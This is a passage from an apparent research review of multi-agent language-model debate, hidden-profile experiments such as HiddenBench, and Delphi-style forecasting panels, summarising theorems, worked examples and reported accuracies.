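| Constant | 34.0 | 55.0 | 76.0 | 66.7% right |
| Proportional to the share | 21.6 | 52.5 | 81.6 | All right |
| Proportional to its square | 19.4 | 51.3 | 82.2 | All right from above 33.3%, all wrong from below |

If *a* and *b* are equal, the proportional rule produces no change on average, as in Choi and colleagues' theorem. The squared rule then has its dividing line at 50% and reproduces majority herding. Under the squared rule, a group's average accuracy is not enough to predict the result, because discussion raises accuracy on questions most agents get right and lowers it on questions most get wrong. Averaging over both kinds of question can hide these opposite changes and make the rates look constant.

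### No new information from the same evidence

When all agents have the same evidence, their messages cannot add any information about the right answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this as follows. Let *Y* be the right answer, *X* the evidence that everyone has, and *X*₁ to *X*ₖ the evidence that individual agents hold. If the private evidence contains nothing relevant beyond *X*, then

information about *Y* in all the messages, given *X* = 0

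An agent's messages can depend only on its evidence, earlier messages and the randomness of sampling. That randomness is unrelated to the truth, so however long the discussion lasts, the transcript contains no information about the truth that was not already in *X*. A perfect reasoner who had *X* would give the same answer before and after reading the transcript.

The extra computation may still help because language models are imperfect reasoners. The question "What are the prime factors of 8,633?" determines its answer, but a model may fail to find it. If a peer writes "89 × 97", the model can check the answer with one multiplication instead of searching for the factors, even though the message contains no information beyond what the question already determines.

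Independent samples also use extra computation, and one of them might find the same factors. The theorem therefore does not imply that debate is worse than voting with the same number of tokens, and only experiments can compare them. The theorem also does not cover agents that know different things. Facts that only one model learned in training are effectively private evidence, even when the prompts are identical.

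Private evidence can also be useful only when combined. Suppose three agents each see the result of one fair coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two results give no clue, but all three give the answer. If the agents share their results, discussion can therefore determine the answer, which no vote over their separate answers can do.

### Similar models and shared concepts

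According to Choi and colleagues, Estornell and Liu found in 2024 that debates often converge on the majority opinion even when it reflects a common misconception. Qian cites the same paper for debates among similar models. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives a formula that shows how this can happen. A model is assumed to answer from a "latent concept", an unstated way of understanding the question. For the puzzle about a rolling circle, one concept is that only the two circumferences matter, and another is that the length of the path taken by the circle's centre matters. After reading *n* responses, an agent gives each concept a weight in proportion to

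P(concept) × P(question | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × … × P(response *n* | concept)

The first two terms represent the agent's own view, and the paper calls the product of the others "debate-induced skew". Suppose an agent initially considers a right and a wrong concept equally likely, and each response is four times as likely under the concept it fits as under the other. If all five responses fit the wrong concept, the odds in its favor become 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1.

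Multiplying the terms treats the five responses as independent. If they come from copies with the same misconception, multiplying counts one error five times, and the odds should be little more than 4 to 1. If the responses are diverse, multiplying can strengthen a correct answer.

### When a correct response is enough

In 2025, Hu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied when to start a debate) used the same kind of formula to prove that debate can beat a vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) summarise the conditions in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. Once an agent's concept is known, the question and the earlier messages must make no further difference to its response. The initial responses must also include a "correct seed", one that fits the true concept better than any other.

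Under these conditions, by the theorem, agents are more likely to be right in the next round than they would be without the seed, but they can still be very unlikely to be right. If one of the five responses in the example fits the right concept and four fit the wrong one, the odds against the right concept are 64 to 1. Its probability is about 1.5%, compared with 0.1% when all five responses are wrong.

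To overcome four such wrong responses, the correct response would have to be more than 256 times as likely under the right concept as under the wrong one. A proof the other agents can check might be that convincing, but a bare answer would not. Hu and colleagues need further "regularity" conditions to show that the debate's final answer is right more often than the initial vote.

Yoa and colleagues argue that this result and Choi and colleagues' theorem are compatible because they apply to different situations. They propose that one agent, the leader, should consult peers only when it is unsure of its answer, and they prove that

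gain over the leader alone ≥ P(leader unsure) × P(correct seed among the peers consulted) × improvement from seeing it

If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, finds a correct seed on half of those, and is 20 percentage points more accurate after seeing one, accuracy rises by at least 3 points. However, the proof assumes that a correct seed always helps by at least that amount and that peers without one do no harm on average, so it assumes most of its conclusion. The gain is also measured against a single agent, so it does not show that debate is more accurate than a vote.

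### Finding the right answer and recognising it

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the problem into two parts. At least one agent has to propose the right answer, and the final step has to choose it even if most agents gave another. They use "recoverable headroom" for the share of questions on which someone proposes the right answer but the vote is wrong. The gain from debate is then

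gain = (headroom × share recovered) + (share of questions with no right proposal × share newly solved) − (share on which the vote was right × share lost)

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the initial vote is right on 70, a minority of agents has the right answer on 20, and no agent has it on 10. If debate corrects 30% of the 20 and 10% of the 10 but makes 5% of the 70 wrong, the net gain is 6 + 1 − 3.5 = 3.5 questions. If it makes 10% of the 70 wrong, the net gain is zero.

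This equation is true of any method, including choosing at random, so it shows where gains come from but does not predict whether they will occur. Zhao and colleagues extend the count model to describe how agents might recognise a right answer. For each answer, they add the weight of the evidence from checking it to its initial count and the number of peers that gave it.

An agent might start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. It reads five initial answers, including its own, of which one is right and four are wrong. The counts become 4 and 6, and its belief in the right answer falls to 40%. If checking then adds 4 to the right answer and 1 to the wrong one, the counts become 8 and 7, and its belief in the right answer rises to 53%.

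Checking raises belief in the right answer only if that answer's share of the new evidence is larger than its current share of the counts. Here the right answer had 40% of the counts and received 80% of the new evidence. If checking had instead added 2 to the right answer's count and 3 to the rest, in proportion to the existing counts, the agent's belief would have stayed at 40%.

Explaining successful debate by evidence that nobody can observe directly risks being circular. To address this, Zhao and colleagues held the proposed answers fixed and varied the evidence that accompanied them. Correct evidence made the right answer more probable, and they could express its effect as a number of additional supporting peers. They also found that Qwen2.5-3B showed no upward drift during debate, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept a lead over the initial vote.

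To get more correct proposals, researchers made slightly different versions of one model by adding random noise to its weights, then chose a group whose members could answer different questions. Groups with more room to improve on a vote gained more from debate. Some of that relationship is unavoidable, because debate can improve on a vote only where the vote is wrong.

Even ordinary debate did better than voting in their tests. With a budget of 20 responses per question, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% across eight question sets with debate and 71.6% with voting. But most of the lead came from one set of 60 moral questions, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, debate averaged 78.3% and voting 77.5%.

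### The same answers under different assumptions

The table applies all these assumptions to one agent that starts with a 60% chance of giving the right answer and reads five initial answers, including its own. It shows the agent's chance of being right afterwards. The last column averages this chance over every possible number of right answers among the five, each of which is right with probability 60%.

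| Assumption | Three of five right | Two right | One right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer adds one to a count of 3 or 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Constant rates, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Each answer is independent evidence with a weight of 4 to 1 | 86 | 27 | 2 | 70 |
| Counts plus evidence from checking, 4 for right and 1 for wrong | 67 | 60 | 53 | 67 |

The counts produce no average gain because peers are right only as often as the agent already believes, and the update does not depend on whether an answer is true. Constant rates produce a gain here only because 60% is below their threshold of 66.7%. Treating answers as independent evidence gives the largest average gain, but it also makes the agent most confident in a wrong majority. Such majorities are more common than the average accounts for if the agents are copies with shared errors. Of the three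 assumptions under which the number of correct peers matters, which excludes constant rates, only checking keeps the agent's chance of being right above half when only one answer is right, and only if checking favors the truth.

An experiment could distinguish these cases by recording how often agents switch answers when one peer disagrees with them, when two do, and so on. It would record this separately for agents that start right and agents that start wrong. If three right peers persuade a wrong agent no more often than three wrong peers persuade a right one, the agents are following the majority. If the right peers persuade more often, something in their messages helps agents recognise the right answer.

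## Hidden profiles, where each member holds different facts

Discussion can add information about the right answer only when agents have different evidence. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

### How the task misleads a group

Suppose a committee of three must choose between two candidates, Novak and Ortiz. All three members know the same two points in Novak's favor. Each also knows one point in Ortiz's favor that the others don't, and every point counts equally.

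| | Points for Novak | Points for Ortiz | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Led a large team, interviewed well | Cut costs | Novak, 2 to 1 |
| Member 2 | Led a large team, interviewed well | Kept every client | Novak, 2 to 1 |
| Member 3 | Led a large team, interviewed well | Speaks the local language | Novak, 2 to 1 |
| All facts together | Led a large team, interviewed well | Cut costs, kept every client, speaks the local language | Ortiz, 3 to 2 |

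Before the discussion, all three members vote for Novak. If only member 1 mentions a private fact, the other two see a tie and member 1 still prefers Novak. If two members mention theirs, the third has all five facts and switches to Ortiz, but the other two see a tie. Everyone prefers Ortiz only once all three private facts have been mentioned.

### Research on human groups

Stasser and Titus introduced the task in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three candidates. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when the facts were split among the members.

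Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *q*, independently of the others, then a fact known to *n* people comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.4, a fact that all three committee members know comes up 78% of the time and a private one 40% of the time. All three private facts come up in the same discussion only 6% of the time (0.4³), even though nobody is trying to hide anything.

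Early preferences add to the problem because people tend to mention facts that support the option they already favor (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*). The reasoning agents on Mansuri and colleagues' hiring panels did the same.

In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies. Groups mentioned shared information more than private information, by about two standard deviations. Groups whose members each held only some of the facts were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full set.

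Preferences also affect how people judge the facts they hear. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) replaced the live discussion with a transcript. Each participant received some facts about job candidates and then read a discussion in which the speakers had exchanged all the information. Most participants whose own facts had been misleading still failed to identify the best candidate.

Alsobay and colleagues found a similar gap between hearing facts and using them. They had 281 groups of five people choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With each favorable fact counted as +1 and each unfavorable one as −1, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, but every member's own facts favored the runner-up. GPT-4o facilitated some of the groups. It knew none of the facts and often asked quiet members to contribute. These groups mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups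 without a facilitator, but the difference in how often they chose the best city was not significant (23% with a facilitator, 31% without).

If the groups without a facilitator had added up the facts they mentioned, giving each equal weight, 60% of them would have chosen the best city, about twice as many as did. For groups with GPT-4o, the figure would have been 63%. But the researchers chose the equal weights, and some people may have had good reasons to care more about one fact than another. The experiment also had no groups that received all the facts.

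Disagreement before the discussion helps groups find the best option. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, gave 135 groups of three a personnel decision with four candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even when nobody favored the right candidate, and better still when someone did. The groups that disagreed discussed the case more intensively and were somewhat less biased towards shared facts and their own preferences. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, later built a general model around intensity and bias, applying both to what a group discusses and to how its members process it.

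Whether a group believes its task can be solved may also matter. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes a murder-mystery experiment in which some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit and others believed they did not. When the critical clues were private, the groups that believed they had enough evidence found the culprit more often.

### HiddenBench

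*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles for language models that was first released in 2025. In one task, four agents must choose between a hill, a town beyond a tunnel and a city across a bridge. The shared facts make the hill look worst, since a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two private facts rule out the tunnel in the same way. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

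Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, all from 2025 or earlier. They also gave three of the tasks to groups of people. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| | Tasks | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 65 | – | 30.1 | 80.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65 | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |
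| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| People | 3 | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |

On the three shared tasks, people did worse than GPT-4.1 when they had all the facts but better when they had to pool them. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between people's first and last columns, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1. Three tasks are too few to establish that people are generally better than models at pooling facts, and Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 59% of its gap on the full benchmark.

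The Gemini models did best overall, with Gemini-2.5-Flash reaching 55.0% after discussion and the smaller Flash-Lite 39.4%. A model's ability to solve the tasks alone was a poor predictor of how well its groups did. After discussion, groups of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower than the model did alone with all the facts, and discussion did not improve GPT-5-nano's score. In the transcripts, agents in stronger groups noted when a peer's point was new to them and asked for missing facts, while agents in weaker groups agreed on an option before they had shared their private facts.

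There is little evidence on newer models. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a hidden profile to four models. In the basic setting, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored zero. But every accuracy they report is zero, one third, two thirds or 100%, so each probably comes from only about three votes. They also observed that agents given instructions based on theories of good collaboration sometimes treated these as a reason to be polite, and agreed early.

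### Whether agents fail to share facts or to use them

To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues ran a Reveal-All condition on 18 of the tasks. A program attached everything an agent knew to its first message, so the agents no longer had to decide what to disclose. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A "secretary" agent that summarised the disclosed facts after each round helped less, raising accuracy to 24.1% and 71.3%, respectively.

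These models could evidently use the facts once they had them, unlike most of the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment. For GPT-4.1, however, the task selection partly guaranteed this, because GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks and the researchers kept only those that it answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts. Gemini's result is better evidence because Gemini played no part in the selection. Some small models also fail at the reasoning. In *Consilience*, a 2026 paper on controlling such discussions, Qwen3-4B chose correctly on only 36.9% of HiddenBench tasks when it had every fact.

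Asking agents to share information worked less well than having a program share it for them. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when agents were told in the prompt that they might have different information, and to 46.7% when they were told to share everything. Longer discussions did not consistently raise accuracy, which was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. With only three tasks, though, the differences are uncertain.

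Li and colleagues also report that larger groups gained less from discussion, with an improvement of 34.8 percentage points for groups of three agents and 0.6 for groups of seven. But each group size had its own tasks, and the groups of seven had only five, so their tasks may have been harder to solve by discussion.

Instructing one of four agents to be adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. This instructed dissent differs from the disagreement that helped human groups, whose members actually preferred different candidates.

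### Split evidence with a small model

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 artificial hidden profiles with four options each. Every agent saw the same four criteria, which favored a wrong option, plus two of six others, which favored the right one.

| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5 |
| Random choice | 25.0 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8 |
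| Debate | 18.2 |
| Vote over five answers from split facts | 7.7 |
| Vote over 30 answers from split facts | 1.0 |

Every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6.0% of the items. All six criteria may have come up somewhat more often. The five agents held two criteria each, so some criteria had more than one holder and could come up even if one holder left them out.

The agents also rarely abandoned the wrong option once they agreed on it. The wrong option made up 78.7% of their initial answers. When an agent and its four peers all favored it, the agent switched 4.4% of the time in debate, compared with 63.0% when it read irrelevant messages. In a smaller test on 50 items, DeepSeek-R1-14B, which wrote 94% of its text as private reasoning, answered every item correctly when given all the facts but none correctly after a debate in which each agent held different facts.

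Debate beat a vote over 30 answers by 17 points while using about the same number of tokens. This is weaker evidence for debate than it would be on ordinary questions, because voting does unusually badly here. Each answer rests on misleading evidence, so adding answers makes the wrong option more certain to win. Any procedure that spreads the answers across the options will therefore beat the vote, and choosing at random beats it by 24 points.

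Debate's advantage could thus come from agents leaving the wrong option for reasons unrelated to the facts. If exchanging facts had produced the gain, real messages should have worked better than irrelevant ones, but they worked worse. The irrelevant messages were an imperfect control because that condition used 48% more tokens. They also came from items with the same four candidate names, so they could push an agent towards any of the four, which may be why accuracy in that condition was so close to chance.

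### Controlling what agents exchange

Newer methods try to get private facts into the discussion without relying on agents to volunteer them. The simplest is Li and colleagues' Exchange-then-Decide protocol. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the same 18 tasks as Reveal-All, the protocol raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Flash-Lite.

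These figures probably overstate the improvement over ordinary discussion. GPT-4.1 had averaged 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks and Gemini-2.5-Flash 55.0% on all 65, far above their starting points here. The 18 tasks used here are unlikely to have all been exceptionally hard, because 15 of them were a random sample. The baseline discussions may instead have used different settings.

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, use a separate controller to direct the discussion. Each turn works as follows:

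1. Every agent reports how probable it thinks each option is.
2. The controller measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added new evidence, and whether the group has become confident too early.
3. It then chooses an action. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a fact nobody has mentioned, or contribute after having said little.
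4. For the first two actions, the speaker is the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average. For the other two, it is the agent that has spoken least.
5. The agents read the new message and update their beliefs.

Before acting, the system tries the alternatives and compares the states of discussion they would lead to. Babu and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the proposed action is within a calibrated margin of the best alternative, as measured by the controller's own score for the discussion. The guarantee holds for each round separately and does not cover whether the final answer is correct.

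Across 12 models, the best controller, which follows fixed rules, averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% for discussions in which agents spoke in a fixed order. Agents that had all the facts and voted without discussion averaged 70%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which did badly in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates, accuracy was 80.0% with the controller, 35.4% with fixed-order discussion and 61.0% when agents had all the facts and voted without discussion. Removing the action that invites quiet agents to contribute lowered accuracy the most on average, which is consistent with undisclosed facts being the main obstacle.

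The comparison may not be entirely fair. The controllers may have faced a smaller and possibly easier set of tasks, because their scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the other scores are consistent with 65 tasks run three times each. The controllers also used extra model calls to try out alternative actions, and the ordinary discussions did not have the same budget in the main comparison. On a second benchmark, about group travel, the rule-based controller led by less, 65.4% to 49.8%.

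*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of protocols on 56 hidden profiles, with the budget held equal. In some protocols, agents only pass on facts as given, which separates sharing evidence from arguing about it. In one, an agent may post an analysis only after it has collected every private fact. The software running the discussion labels each message with the private facts it contains. Outside an experiment, nobody has a complete list of those facts, so a practical system would need another way to decide when agents had shared enough.

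### Why a vote cannot replace the exchange

If the committee's three private facts had favored Novak instead of Ortiz, every member would still have voted for Novak. Because the votes are the same in both cases, no method of counting them can show which candidate is the right choice. Stated confidence might give a hint, since three points to none is a stronger case than two to one, but it would not reveal what the other members know.

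The agents therefore have to share their facts, not only their choices. One message from each agent can be enough, without a debate, if it contains the relevant facts, as in Reveal-All. If all the facts fit into one prompt, a single agent may be better. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, one agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, while the debate was right 18.2% of the time and used 23,604 tokens. Discussion is most useful when the agents hold more material than fits into one prompt, or when confidentiality rules prevent them from pooling it all. They then have to work out which of their facts the others need.

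## The Delphi method and revised estimates

When a group has pooled its facts and the answer is still uncertain, as in a forecast, its members can compare estimates. Doing so in a meeting, however, exposes them to pressure from one another. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to let experts compare estimates without meeting.

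### How the method works

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) presents the method as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. In the experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States (described in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*). Their initial estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after several questionnaires the range was 167 to 360. The experiment showed that the method produces agreement, but nobody knew the right number, so it could not test whether the estimates were accurate.

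The Delphi method has four parts. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, combines the second and third, and explains which problem of face-to-face groups each part is meant to reduce.

| Part | Procedure | Problem it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Members answer questionnaires, and nobody learns who gave which answer | Dominant individuals, such as whoever talks most |
| Repeated rounds | Members answer the same question several times | Irrelevant talk about personal and group interests |
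| Controlled feedback | Between rounds, members receive only a summary, such as the median and the range of the middle half | The same |
| Statistical combination | The median of the final estimates becomes the group's answer | Pressure to conform, since members need not agree |

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method in which members whose estimates fall outside the middle half can defend or reconsider them. A well-informed outlier can then explain their estimate, but members near the median do not have to justify theirs in the same way.

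### Comparison with meetings and averages

Dalkey tested the method by asking students to estimate almanac figures, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five answered 20 questions. Each group discussed half of them face to face and answered the other half through four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaire median was more accurate than the discussion consensus on 13 questions and less accurate on seven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

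In a second experiment, 23 people made estimates, saw the group's median and middle range, and estimated again. The median became more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four, and it stayed the same on eight. The participants then discussed the questions in groups of two or three, after which the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight. Feedback therefore seemed to help slightly and discussion hardly at all, though 20 questions are too few to be sure of either.

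In *Delphi Assessment*, RAND researcher Sackman (1974) judged the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires.

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the later experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of individual estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group methods.

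A count of wins does not show how large the gains were. Rowe and Wright also caution that laboratory versions often differed from the original method in their members' expertise and in the feedback they received. When the final round is more accurate than the average of the first, the improvement may come from thinking about the question again rather than from feedback. Separating these effects requires a group that re-estimates without feedback, just as studies of debate need a reflection control.

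### When estimates converge without improving

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) included such a control in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They recruited 144 students in 12 groups of 12 and paid them for accurate estimates of six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered every question five times. Between attempts, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and nothing on the other two.

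When students saw other people's estimates, their own became more alike, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. The right answer also became less likely to fall near the middle of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident.

A simple identity explains how people can improve individually while the group does not:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

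Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people estimate 70, 90 and 170. Their average is 110, so its squared error is 100. The average individual squared error is about 1,967 and the variance is about 1,867. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the estimates become 90, 100 and 140. The average individual squared error falls to about 567, but the variance falls by the same amount, to about 467, and the average is still 110.

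### Influence and the final average

Whether the average itself moves depends on how much weight people give one another. DeGroot (1974), in *Reaching a Consensus*, models each person's new estimate as a weighted average of everyone's current estimates:

new estimate of person *i* = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x* stands for the current estimates, and each person's weights add up to 1. If the three people above weight everyone equally, they all reach 110 after one round.

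Now suppose that one of them is influential. This person puts a weight of 80% on their own estimate and 10% on each of the others. The other two each put 50% on their own estimate and 50% on the influential person's. The estimates still converge, but the members' initial estimates no longer count equally. If *v* is the share of the final consensus that comes from a member's initial estimate, then for either of the less influential members

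*v* = (0.1 × *v* of the influential member) + (0.5 × *v*)

so their *v* is one fifth of the influential member's. The final consensus counts the influential member's initial estimate five times and the other two once each. The result depends greatly on who that member is.

| Influential member's initial estimate | Final consensus | Distance from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 110.0 | 10.0 |
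| 70 | 87.1 | 12.9 |
| 90 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| 170 | 144.3 | 44.3 |

In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested this with 1,360 people online. In networks of 40, each person made an estimate and revised it twice after seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to. In decentralised networks, everyone was connected to four others. In centralised ones, one person was connected to all the others, who could see only that person's estimates. Control groups received no information about other people's estimates.

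In the decentralised networks, the group's average became more accurate even as the estimates converged. The centralised groups moved towards the central person's estimate, which could improve or reduce their accuracy. According to the researchers, the decentralised networks improved because people with more accurate initial estimates tended to revise them less.

DeGroot's rule shows why that would help. Suppose that the three people see only the group's average. The one who estimated 90 moves 20% of the way to the average each round, while the other two move halfway. Their initial estimates then count in the ratio 5 to 2 to 2, and they converge on 103.3 instead of 110. Dalkey had seen a related pattern in his students, who changed their answers by an amount that depended on their distance from both the group's median and the right answer, which nobody had told them.

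The difference in networks cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree, because the groups of 12 had no central member either; everyone in them saw the same information. That study had only 24 group estimates for each kind of feedback, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Together, the results suggest that seeing other estimates helps when the better-informed members stick to their own and nobody else has unusual influence.

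### Agents that negotiate a number

Language-model agents that have to agree on a number often behave much as DeGroot's rule describes. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave groups of two to eight GPT-3.5 agents random numbers between 0 and 100 and asked them to reach a common value, without suggesting how. In most of the 2,400 runs, the agents ended close to the average of their initial numbers. They usually moved straight to the average of the current values.

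Both the prompts and the communication network could let one agent determine the group's final value. An agent prompted to be stubborn hardly changed its value, and a partner prompted to be suggestible gradually moved to match it. When one agent could send its value to the others but not receive theirs, they all ended at that agent's value. Two suggestible agents sometimes kept swapping values and never agreed. In another run, one agent misread the others' intentions and moved to 81, and the rest followed.

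None of these numbers was right or wrong, so averaging them was a sensible way to complete the task. Averaging would be harmful if agents carried the habit over to questions where one of them has good evidence, as when the teams in Pappu and colleagues' study compromised with their expert.

### Delphi panels of language models

Early Delphi studies with language models used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had 50 agents with professional roles forecast 100 events over up to five rounds. They gave more weight to agents whose forecasts changed least, which helps only if steady agents are also more accurate. In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) had agents with different nationalities and careers discuss the future of AI.

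Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Five agents receive the same evidence and question, each with a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.
2. Each agent gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
3. A mediator, also a language model, summarises the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of disagreement, without identifying who said what.
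4. The agents read the summary and revise their estimates.
5. A program combines the final estimates, usually by taking their mean or median.

Lorenz and Fritz checked the panels against known quantities by having them predict how often AI systems succeeded on three cybersecurity benchmarks. A panel saw the results of every system but one and estimated the missing result. Across the benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, whereas predicting the mean of the other systems gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. Predicted and actual success rates correlated at 0.91 to 0.98.

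On one benchmark, the correlation is high in large part because some types of task are much easier than others. Patching a flaw, for example, is much easier than finding one. Within each type of task, the correlation averaged 0.71. Memory does not seem to explain the results. On the one benchmark released before the models' training cutoff, their errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the success rates without seeing the other systems' results.

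These benchmark tests show that the models could make good estimates from the evidence, but they used only one round, so they don't show whether Delphi feedback improves those estimates. They also give little reason to trust the agents' judgment of their own uncertainty, because the agents' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

### Agreement with human panels

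The comparisons with human experts did use two rounds. Murray and colleagues had asked two panels of human experts how likely an attacker was to develop malware successfully with help from language models of different abilities. Averaged over five levels of ability, the two human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points. The estimates from GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel's by 5.0 points, and those from Opus 4.1's panel by 12.8. Opus's estimates were higher than the first human panel's and the second human panel's were lower, so Opus must have been even further from the second.

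In a ransomware study led by Barrett, the model panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. With the most capable AI assistance, the experts' median was 30 groups of attackers, compared with 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus. The third comparison used Bamber and colleagues' study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, both models estimated about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120.

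Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, so agreement with experts is limited evidence of accuracy. The comparison does show that the models' judgments are least dependable far from known baselines. The models also disagreed with each other there, and their medians for sea-level rise by 2300 under strong warming differed by a factor of 2.6.

### What personas, models and rounds contribute

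Lorenz and Fritz used the ransomware study to compare two sources of variation. The table gives the average difference between estimates, in percentage points.

| Comparison | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

In the first round, changing the model made twice as much difference as changing the persona. In the malware study, replacing the security-expert personas with five identical "superforecaster" personas moved the panel's estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. Five personas on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five people with different training.

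Feedback removed most of the difference between personas but little of the difference between models. Each panel ran on one model and received feedback only from its own members, so the result does not show whether different models would converge in a mixed panel.

The second round made the panels look more certain, but it is unknown whether it made them more accurate. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first-round estimates and the disagreement between base models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

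One ransomware question shows how feedback can remove a correct estimate. The agents had to estimate the average ransom among victims who pay, which was $550,000 before attackers had help from AI. The information sheet stated that only 30% of victims pay, and the question was ambiguous about whether to include victims who don't. Four of the five agents on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000.

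Only one agent on the Opus panel read the question as intended, and its first estimate for the least capable AI assistance was $575,000. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert was notably higher, the agent cut its estimate to $275,000, reasoning that it was "an outlier on the high side". Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. When the researchers clarified the question and started again, all ten agents gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000.

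### Whether anonymity helps copies of one model

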